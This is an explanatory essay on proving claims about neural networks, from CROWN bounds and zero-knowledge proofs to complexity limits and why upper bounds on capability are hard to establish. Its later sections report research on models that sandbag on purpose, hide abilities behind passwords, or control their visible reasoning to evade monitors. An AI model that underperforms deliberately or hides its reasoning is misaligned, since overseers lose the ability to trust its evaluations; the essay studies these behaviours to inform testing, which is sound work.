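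Any claim that CROWN confirms is true, unless rounding errors affected the calculation. If it can't confirm a claim, either the claim is false or the lines were too loose. Zhong and colleagues tested CROWN on 100 claims about each of several networks, all of the form "small changes to this input do not change the answer". It confirmed at least 93 for each network that reads handwritten digits, 54 for one that sorts medical questions by risk, 18 for one that steers a lunar lander and only 3 for one that distinguishes text written by people from text written by robots. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be false, so these numbers do not show how often CROWN fails to confirm a true claim.

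### Proofs that keep the weights private

PANDA reduces the computation in its zero-knowledge proofs by leaving out CROWN's search for good lines. The search can take a long time, but the owner does it before the proof begins. The proof only has to show that the lines are valid and that the arithmetic is right. For a ReLU, it shows that the lines are valid by showing that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the range and that the lower line is 0 or z.

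Some networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a ReLU. The owner then has to show that a line stays above the curve at each of the infinitely many points in a range. The gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the curve and the line have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope in at most two places, so the owner needs to check at most four points.

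PANDA takes about five minutes on a network of 2.9 million weights, depending on the network's activation function. On one processor core, it took 226 seconds with ReLUs and up to 334 seconds with an S-shaped function. CROWN by itself needs less than half a second, so nearly all of this time comes from adding privacy.

Earlier systems could handle only very small networks. FairProof, from 2024, proves that characteristics such as race or gender do not affect a network's decision in a particular case. It checks combinations of units being on or off, and can handle only about 100 weights. When Zhong and colleagues tried it on a digit-reading network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, four of five proofs were unfinished after an hour and the fifth ran out of memory. PANDA took 23 seconds for the same network. Two other systems, FairZK and OATH, use aggregate statistics to prove that a network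 is fair on average across a whole population.

PANDA still has gaps that would matter to a suspicious opponent. It rounds every number to an integer, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding can never make a false claim pass. In their tests on digit-reading networks, the rounded bounds differed from CROWN's by at most about 6%, but A chooses its own weights and could look for ones where the rounding errors work in its favour. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival system, Azkaban, closes this gap but is slower. The PANDA code they timed also leaves out the parts that hide the weights. They expect those parts to add only a small constant factor to the running time.

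The more serious limit is that each proof covers only a small region around one input. For a digit reader, the region might contain one picture of a 7 and every picture that differs from it only slightly at each pixel. Another person's 7 needs a new proof. A proof that the two-unit network rejects everything within 5 of 55 doesn't help predict what it does at 40.

Small regions are even less useful when the input is text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a small region around one message's numbers may contain no other message. In that case, a reworded offer from B falls outside the region, and A's proof doesn't cover it.

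### How hard the general problem is

For ReLU networks, one method always finishes with the right answer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains how to rewrite such a network as a logical formula. A ReLU with input z becomes the statement "either z is at most 0 and the output is 0, or z is above 0 and the output is z". Joined together, these statements form one long formula containing only sums, multiplication by fixed numbers, comparisons and logical words such as "and", "not" and "for every". An algorithm can decide whether any formula of this kind is true, which means the problem is decidable. The method covers many useful claims, including that two networks always choose the same answer, but it can take an enormous amount of time.

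Deciding whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network give a certain output is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, like "o is between 50 and 60". A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all the others.

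A logic puzzle shows why. Each variable must be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds, for example "x or y or not z". The puzzle is NP-complete when each clause has three terms. In the network version, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a unit that gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, which for the example is max(0, z − x − y). To penalise values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The network outputs minus the sum of the clause units and these penalties.

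The network outputs 0 if its inputs solve the puzzle and a negative number otherwise. A fast way to tell whether the output is negative for every input would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a given puzzle of this kind has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time methods. It had no public answer in late November, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

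A month earlier, OpenAI said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve these logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is false, verification may be easier than researchers assumed, even if no polynomial-time method exists.

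A practical polynomial-time method would let A and B check many claims about networks that they cannot feasibly check now, but it would also break the cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that let A keep its weights secret.

Language models read text of varying length, which can make such proofs harder. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts will accept at least one. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied the same question for a simpler kind of transformer, in which each position in the text draws information from exactly one other position.

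In the table, NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the witness and the time to check it can be exponentially large. EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with exponential memory.

| Network | Length of the input | Difficulty of finding out whether any input gives the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with linear conditions | Fixed | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder whose attention goes only to the top-scoring positions, with a ReLU network in the scoring and position codes that can carry a running sum | Unlimited | Undecidable |
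| The same | At most n tokens | NP-complete if difficulty is measured against n itself, NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in n |
| Transformer encoder that stores every number in a fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, but at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

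Undecidable means that no program can give the right answer for every network of that kind. Sälzer and colleagues proved undecidability by translating a tile-laying puzzle, which no program can solve in every case, into a question about transformers. The result still holds if the network's precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but not if the precision is fixed, as it is on real hardware.

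The EXPSPACE result applies at fixed precision. It holds whether or not P equals NP, because mathematicians have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time method. However, Bergsträßer and colleagues allow texts of any length, while a real language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context.

### Rice's theorem and finite contexts

An agent also includes the program around its network, which can repeat steps, keep notes and call tools. Rice's theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single checker can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

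No checker can determine, for every agent, whether it would ever accept a share below 45. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and, if P finishes, accepts a share of 44. This agent accepts a share below 45 only if P finishes. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem applies to claims about what a program does, not to claims about what is written in it, such as the number of weights. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A network with a finite context and fixed-precision numbers has only finitely many possible inputs, so every question about its answers can in principle be decided by running it on each one. The same is true of a whole agent if its memory and number of steps are limited.

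In practice, there are too many messages to check. B could write 10^250 messages in 50 tokens, and a computer that had checked a trillion a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^29 by now.

### What hardness results leave open

All these results concern methods that must work for every network of a certain kind. A needs a proof about only one network, which may be easy to analyze. For example, suppose a network has 400 billion weights, and its last layer multiplies everything by zero and then subtracts 1. It rejects every offer, and anyone can see why from the last layer alone.

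Sälzer and colleagues also note that their theorem does not rule out methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer. CROWN is such a method, and it runs in polynomial time because it can fail to prove true claims. The hardness results therefore cannot show that A's claim has no proof, but they do mean that A cannot count on finding one just because the claim is true.

### Short witnesses and long certificates

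A can prove that its network behaves a certain way on at least one input by showing such an input. If A claims that its network refuses every bad offer, one accepted bad offer would disprove this, but a refusal confirms it only for that offer. To prove the claim, A needs a certificate that covers every bad offer.

A short certificate sometimes exists. For the two-unit network on offers from 50 to 60, the certificate consists of the two lines o − 50 and 60 − o, which add up to 10. For the network built from a logic puzzle, A would have to certify that the puzzle has no solution, and no known kind of certificate is always short for such puzzles. Trying every combination of true and false would work, but 100 variables have about 10^30 combinations.

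The class coNP consists of claims that no witness exists, where a witness would be short and easy to check. If NP and coNP are equal, every true claim in coNP has a certificate of polynomial length. Most researchers have long expected the two classes to differ, but nobody has published a proof. Even if they are equal, a short certificate might take an impractically long time to find.

A witness for a "there is" claim can also be very long if the input can be. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how a small transformer can check that a text lists all 2^N binary numbers with N digits in order, with a symbol after each one. They use such lists to make the transformer check every step of a long computation written out in the text. The length of the shortest text that the network accepts can then be doubly exponential in the network's size, growing roughly like 2^(2^N). For N = 10, that number has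 309 digits, so the witness exists but is too long for anyone to write down. Real language models have a limited context, and a witness can't be longer than the context, so "there is" claims about them have witnesses of manageable size.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Perhaps every true claim has a short explanation, even if some may have no short proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations in which different inputs always give different outputs.

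Suppose a reversible circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output ending in ten zeros, so about a thousand would be expected to do so. The chance that none would is roughly e^(−1,024), or less than one in 10^444.

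Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. According to the conjecture, a polynomial-time checker exists that reads a circuit together with a text of polynomial length, which can serve as an explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some text makes the checker accept.
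- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no text does.

The 99% makes this much weaker than requiring proofs. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as deciding whether a logic puzzle has no solution. Given a puzzle, one can build a circuit that returns its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and otherwise flips the last n bits. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in zeros only if it contains a solution. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

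The conjecture matters to the Alignment Research Center because a trained network does far better on its training data than a random network would, which is also a kind of coincidence. If the conjecture is true, that supports the hope that such behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check, even if no human could understand it. The centre might give up on explaining networks in this way if the conjecture is false.

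The conjecture remains unsettled, and researchers the centre has spoken to disagree about the intuition behind it. A disproof would show that NP and coNP differ and therefore that P ≠ NP, settling one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The centre suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove or disprove it from them. The centre still thinks someone could find a particular checker that probably works.

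Such a checker would give B less assurance than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. It then has about a 37% chance of having property P. The checker must accept the circuits that have P, and since they don't visibly differ from those that lack it, it would probably accept both. A could deliberately choose a circuit that lacks P and still give B an explanation that the checker accepts.

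## Why it is harder to prove what an agent cannot do

To prove that its network refuses every share below 45, A has to account for every message B could send. To prove that its agent cannot win more than 60% of fights, A also has to account for everything A itself could change, including the prompt, the tools, the computing time and, through further training, the weights. B would value this second proof because it would limit how badly a fight could go for B. A might also want to prove what its agent cannot do, for example if B would disarm only after learning that A's agent cannot break into B's computers.

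### Capability within a budget

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out what a model can do. An elicitation budget limits these. For example, a budget might allow any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, a calculator and a million tokens of output per task, but no further training.

Let E be the set of all the methods that a budget allows, and let s(e) be the network's average score on a fixed set of tasks when A uses method e. The network's capability within the budget is its best score:

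C(E) = max s(e), over all e in E.

As with prompts alone, one method that scores 0.6 proves that C(E) is at least 0.6, but proving that C(E) is below 0.6 requires showing that every method in E scores below 0.6. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and A could combine each with different tools and settings.

Trying prompts at random hardly helps. If B tries a million random prompts and none reaches 0.6, B can be 99% confident that fewer than one prompt in 200,000 does, but about 10^4994 prompts could still reach it. The best prompts are also likely to be readable text, which random tokens almost never produce.

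About 2.3 million random tasks would be enough for B to ensure that no prompt's true success rate is more than five points above its score. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all 10^5000 prompts at once, just as it covered 1,000 networks, because the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts. But someone would have to run all 10^5000 prompts to find the highest score.

Adding to the budget, for example by giving A a new tool, can also make an upper bound on C(E) false. A's old methods still work, so C(E) can rise but not fall, and any lower bound remains true.

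The meaning of "A's network cannot do this" depends on which prompts, training and tools are allowed. If only one particular prompt is allowed, the claim concerns a single score, which B can bound by sampling. If unlimited training is allowed, A could overwrite all the weights, so the claim is about the architecture. If the agent may use a tool that already plays war games well, it can score as well as the tool.

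*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a system could do with its information and tools from what it achieves within a stated budget. Suppose a system must tell whether two random bits are equal but sees only one of them. It will be right half the time on average, however long it reasons. A system that sees both bits could always be right, but on a small budget it might manage only a rule that is always wrong, and would then do worse than the system that sees one bit.

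Liu also proved that if tasks come from a continuous range, no finite number of tests guarantees an accurate picture of a system's behaviour across that range. In the worst case, the error is as large as it was before any testing. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because it applies to an estimate of one average, not to estimates of the system's behaviour on each task.

Published claims often leave the budget out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined research papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. It estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who learns that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not know that the researchers tested a small model without tools.

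### When the prompt contains the method

A prompt can contain much of the solution to a task. It could explain how to do long multiplication, or list the answers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has room for about 16,600 yes-or-no answers. If B draws the tasks after A has fixed the prompt, A can't include the answers, but it can still include a method.

In theory, the right method in the prompt can enable a single transformer of fixed size to compute any computable function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a transformer exists, and that for each function the same prompt works for every input.

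They designed a simple programming language for a machine with two tapes, each a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a digit, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit in the current cell. The prompt is a program in this language. The transformer runs the program one instruction at a time and writes down each step, so it can work out what is on the tapes from its earlier output. This takes an alphabet of only 23 tokens.

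The result does not depend on stored answers, because a finite network cannot memorise infinitely many functions and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

If the theorem applied to A's network, no upper bound on the network's ability at any computable task could hold without limits on the prompt and the amount of text it writes. But Qiu and colleagues proved the theorem for a transformer they built by hand for this purpose, assuming exact arithmetic, attention only to the top-scoring positions, and as many written steps as the program needs. The precision their construction requires grows with the logarithm of the input length and running time.

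Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that letting the context and precision grow with the input amounts to using a different transformer for each length. When both are fixed, what the system can compute depends heavily on how the surrounding program handles text that no longer fits in the context. If the program replaces old text with a summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory and cannot even check whether the two halves of an arbitrarily long text match. If the program lets the network read and write external memory, the system can compute anything computable.

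*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, but that agents built from such transformers, with memory and simple tools, can carry out any computation. These results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they prove little about what A's network cannot do in a war game that fits in its context.

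In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, the transformer works like a computer's processor and the prompt's writer supplies the algorithm, so it is not obvious whether the resulting capability belongs to the transformer or the prompt. If the prompt were a chess program, most people would credit the program with the wins.

The same question arises with real systems. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine weaknesses in a piece of software and built a system around a small model (1.2 billion weights) to look for them. The system found all nine when it included hand-made attack examples, a pattern detector and a tool that checks for crashes. Without those parts, the model did not cause a crash at any of them, and it pointed to the right line of code for two.

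*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes stronger models building such surroundings, called harnesses, for weaker ones. On one test of reasoning about what other people believe, the best harnesses turned the questions into explicit rules. The study treats the quality of a harness as a measure of the stronger model's ability.

B has less reason to care whether a capability comes from A's model or from its prompt or harness, because in a fight B would face the whole system. But B does need to know whether A could have the necessary prompt or harness ready in time. An upper bound on A's capability would therefore have to cover harnesses that nobody has built yet, including ones a future model might build for A.

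### How far scores move with the same weights

These gaps are often large. According to notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools on the exam of that name, and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The exam has 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. With tools, the model could also use up to three million tokens, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

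An agent's effort setting affects its performance even when its tools stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. The model scored from 58 to 66 on an index of general ability, and the highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests of six models given far more tokens than usual and up to 999 attempts at each task. A task counted as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the larger one.

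| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

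The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The small gains also do not show the most these models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

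On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. A stated budget should therefore specify what feedback the agent gets. A's agent could learn from losing many simulated wars, but it may get only one attempt at a real one.

The harness can matter more than either tools or tokens. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on which publicly ranked harness it used.

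Further training changes the weights, but it can reveal abilities that the original weights nearly had. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether Qwen-7B, a small open model, could judge if it could still finish a box-pushing puzzle within its remaining budget. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90%, and the paper concludes that the model already had the ability and only needed the right format. But models trained on one budgeting task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when moved to others, so the training may have taught them something specific to each task.

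There may be no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching it. The definition of C(E) avoids this problem by counting exactly the training runs that the budget allows.

A model's score after thorough fine-tuning can still understate its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on models instructed to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The researchers adjusted the models' attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. On Mistral-24B, this method did better with four examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen, so the fine-tuned score was not the model's limit.

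### Why passing a test certifies only a minimum

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. They point to GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited only 5% of the memory errors in a security test. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

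This explanation is about how hard the testers tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives another, about what the tester can perceive. In Mahran's theory, every agent partitions the possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The theory's one axiom is that an input affects an agent's reply only through the group it falls into.

Mahran then defines an echo test. The evaluator sends an input, and the agent passes if the evaluator cannot distinguish its reply from that input. Suppose the inputs are solutions to a maths problem, each with a final digit from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. There are 20 possible solutions, but the evaluator reads only the digit, so it can distinguish only ten groups.

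An agent that mistakes every 8 for a 3 will fail this test. If two solutions have the same reasoning but one ends in 8 and the other in 3, it has to reply to both in the same way, so at least one reply will have the wrong digit. An agent that reads only digits, but reads them correctly, can pass by returning the right digit with valid reasoning. An agent that also understands the reasoning can send exactly the same replies.

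Passing the test therefore shows that an agent can distinguish everything the evaluator can, but not whether it can distinguish more. Mahran proved that no other test this evaluator can grade would reveal more about which inputs the agent can tell apart. Failing doesn't show the limit of what the agent can distinguish either, unless the agent is cooperating, because an agent that can distinguish more can fail on purpose.

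Having the evaluator read the reasoning as well helps, but only up to a point. An agent that keeps returning valid reasoning will fail on every flawed solution, whether it is hiding its ability to read reasoning or has no such ability. More generally, if a strong agent copies a weak agent's reply to every input, no test of their replies, however clever, can tell them apart.

The theory has several idealisations:

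- The evaluator tries every input, which is impossible for a language model.
- Agents either can or cannot tell two inputs apart, and they carry no memory from one test to the next.
- Replies involve no uncontrolled randomness. If they do, an agent that cannot tell two inputs apart can still pass on both by luck, with a chance of up to one in four, although repeating the test soon makes this unlikely.
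- A strong agent can work out how to imitate a weaker one. Mahran proved that a suitable set of replies exists, not that a real model could find it.

The theory also concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task well but not sufficient. A program that only copies its input passes the echo test but can do nothing else.

Real models are far from perfect imitators. Mahran discusses an experiment in which researchers told models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught most of the attempts that lowered the score, missing 2% to 6% when the models did not know about it and 16% to 36% when they did.

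Under Barnett and Thiergart's explanation, more elicitation might bring the measured score closer to the true limit. Mahran's theory implies that if an agent can still conceal an ability under elicitation, more of the same elicitation will not reveal it. Both agree that behaviour alone cannot establish an upper bound. Mahran adds that anyone who argues from behaviour that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. B can hardly assume this of A, which could prompt its network to play badly.

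### What access to the weights adds

With the weights, B could change the network as well as question it. Mahran describes experiments in which researchers added random noise to models' weights. Models that had been doing their best got steadily worse, but some that had been sandbagging improved. In one setting, Mistral Large's score on 30 maths problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the runs with noise. The noise probably disrupted whatever made the model sandbag before doing much damage to its skill.

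Fine-tuning can also bring out a hidden ability. Researchers have trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, and fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of success, which humans cannot provide for abilities they do not have.

B can use noise and fine-tuning to look for a witness. If they raise the score, B has a better lower bound on what the agent can do, but if they don't, B learns only that these particular changes failed.

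B could also look inside the network as it runs. A probe is a small program that reads some of the network's intermediate numbers to test whether they carry a certain piece of information. Suppose the network represents one input as (3, 1) and another as (3, 8). A probe that reads only the first number gets 3 both times, although the network distinguishes the inputs. Mahran makes the general point that equal readings prove nothing if the probe discards information, although different readings do prove that the representations differ.

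If B compares all the numbers in a layer for two inputs and finds them identical, and everything the network does later depends only on that layer, then the network cannot tell the two inputs apart. This proves inability only for that pair of inputs. A prompt is part of the input, so a different prompt could make the network represent the same two tasks differently.

Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection finds.

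If the budget allows only finitely many combinations of prompts, tools, running time and training, someone could in principle use the weights to prove what the agent cannot do by running every combination. But A lacks a certificate short enough to compute and check, and CROWN's certificates cover regions too small to help.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

AI companies nevertheless argue that their models cannot do certain things. Barnett and Thiergart note that many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it did not show in testing. A defender of these arguments can reasonably reply that testers can be confident a model lacks an ability without a mathematical proof, provided the budget is clear, they have made an honest effort, and the best score is far below the dangerous level.

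Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that testing can provide evidence that people can't misuse a model in a given way. An attacker can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, so if testers are better at this than any attacker and still can't make the model do something dangerous, an attacker probably can't either. The testers may have advantages such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of this lead if the weights leak or the company publishes them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important threats or failing to bring out what models could do.

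Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60% and the testers' best score is 20%. An attacker would need a method that adds 40 points. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets added at most about 12 points on average, far less than 40. However, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. The 40-point margin is reassuring only to the extent that there is good evidence that large jumps are rare for the kind of task in question. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually achieve more with large budgets, so the gains measured on older models may underestimate the gains for newer ones.

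A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by comparing two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument doesn't require an absolute limit on what Opus 5 can do, but it assumes that better elicitation would not help Opus 5 much more than it would help Fable 5.

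The assumption that a model tried its best on a test needs its own evidence. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it also rated the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking. The first finding is some reason to trust the model's scores, but the second weakens it, because a model that can control its visible reasoning could hide sandbagging.

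*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify all the assumptions behind such arguments, and that development stop if they can't. This would make it clearer which part of a safety case might fail, but the conclusion would still be a judgement.

The assumption of honest effort is much harder to defend in a negotiation. A company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has some reason to find them, while A may gain from looking weak. B could try to remove A's discretion by writing the elicitation program itself, including the prompts, tools and training steps. A would run the program on cryptographically committed weights and prove the result in zero knowledge, if proving such long computations became practical. B would then know the best score its program could reach, but A might still know a prompt that does better.

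## Limits on capability that follow from size, architecture and training

Some upper bounds on capability hold whatever prompt A finds, because their proofs don't depend on searching through prompts. They follow from how much the weights can store, what a network can compute in one pass, how hard a problem is for any computer, or how A trained the network.

### How much the weights can store

A network with N weights of b bits each holds Nb bits, which A can set in 2^(Nb) ways. If everything else about the agent stays fixed, each setting produces one behaviour, so A can choose from at most 2^(Nb) behaviours. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this count to calculate how large a network must be to store facts. Suppose a network must be able to learn any set of answers to a million questions, each with 1,024 possible answers. There are 1,024^1,000,000, or 2^10,000,000, such sets, so the network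 needs at least ten million bits, or 625,000 16-bit weights.

The same count limits memorisation. Suppose B draws a random string of K bits and shows it to A, who may then train its network for as long as it likes to reproduce the string from a prompt that both sides agreed beforehand. There are 2^K possible strings, and the 2^(Nb) settings of the weights can produce at most 2^(Nb) of them. A's chance of success is therefore at most

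2^(Nb) / 2^K = 2^(Nb − K).

For a network with one billion 16-bit weights, Nb is 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. If the string is 100 bits longer than that, A's chance is at most 2^−100, or about one in 10^30.

This bound holds for every training method because it counts all possible settings of the weights, including those that no training would find. If A may choose a 1,000-token prompt after seeing the string, the prompt adds about 16,600 bits to the 16 billion, and B can compensate by making the string that much longer. The bound does not hold if the agent has a tool that reads files, since it could keep the string on a disk.

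In practice, networks store much less. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. As the researchers enlarged the data set, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits, a billion weights hold 450 megabytes, less than a quarter of the proved limit.

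Newer measurements vary with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 bits per weight for transformers that memorised random labels. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which falls to about 0.7 when the owner rounds each weight to 4 bits. Tan, Du and Feng retrained all the weights of a small model on random tokens and measured 3.95 bits per weight, the highest figure (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026).

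None of these figures is an upper bound, because each is only what some training run achieved. Tan, Du and Feng got 3.04 bits before they trained the same model 16 times as long. They also trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on top of a network with random weights. One adapter stored 0.71 bits per trained weight, but 3.23 when training could also adjust a single number that scaled the network's output. To prove a limit on how much its network stores, A has to use the full 16 bits per weight.

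### What a declared size tells B

The storage limit matters to B if B fears that A has copied a large body of secret data. A 2-gigabyte network can't hold 3 gigabytes of random data, although it could hold two thirds of it. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so no realistic size limit would show that A's network does not contain it.

A network's size limits how much it can store, but an agent's strength in a fight seldom depends on storing that much. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10^20 entries, far too many for any network. But a program for long multiplication fits in a few hundred bytes and works for numbers of any length. So proving that a network can't store the table doesn't prove that it can't multiply.

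Gong, Liu and Li point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that proving how many weights a model has does not prove that those weights do useful work. A model's size therefore limits how much it can store but doesn't guarantee any minimum level of capability.

B can partly check the declared size of A's network by asking it factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a hidden model's size from the facts it knows, based on measurements that models store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight. If A's network knew far more obscure facts than its declared size could hold, B would have reason to suspect a larger network or a search tool. The relevant size is the total number of weights, even if the model uses only a small fraction of them for each token. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites evidence that such models can store nearly as much knowledge as if they used all their weights.

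### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

A transformer does a limited amount of work before it writes each token, because the text passes only once through a fixed number of layers. If the text can have any length, some very simple tasks are impossible in a single pass, such as telling whether a string of identical letters, like aaaaaa, has even length.

The proof needs assumptions about attention and precision. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) study transformers that compute with exact fractions and whose attention averages over all the top-scoring positions. These transformers have no position codes, the numbers that mark each letter's position, but they can still determine the string's length. If one end marker follows n letters, averaging over all positions gives the marker a share of 1/(n + 1).

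It can use that length only in limited ways. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that these transformers can test exactly those properties of letter counts that can be written as polynomial inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". They can test whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether its length is even. A polynomial in the length n has only finitely many zeros, so it keeps the same sign once n is large enough. Any combination of inequalities in n therefore gives the same answer for all very long strings, while the right answer alternates between yes and no as n increases.

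Bergsträßer and colleagues find the same limit for transformers in which each position attends to only one other, at fixed precision and again without position codes. Language models use a smoother kind of attention, but the paper cites a result that extends such limits to it when precision is fixed. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one letter at a time and carries a small memory forward, does not have this limit because it only has to flip one bit at each letter.

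A position code that marks every second place also solves the problem, because the code at the last letter gives the answer. It would not help to tell whether the number of a's is even in a mixed string such as abbab. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers readily learned to compare two counts but did not readily learn this second task.

Written intermediate steps remove the limit even without position codes. Suppose the agent may write marks after the string, using a fresh pass for each mark, and follows these rules:

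1. If there are as many marks as a's, stop. The length is even if there are equally many X's and Y's, and odd otherwise.
2. If there are fewer marks than a's, write X when the X's and Y's are equal in number, and Y when they are not.

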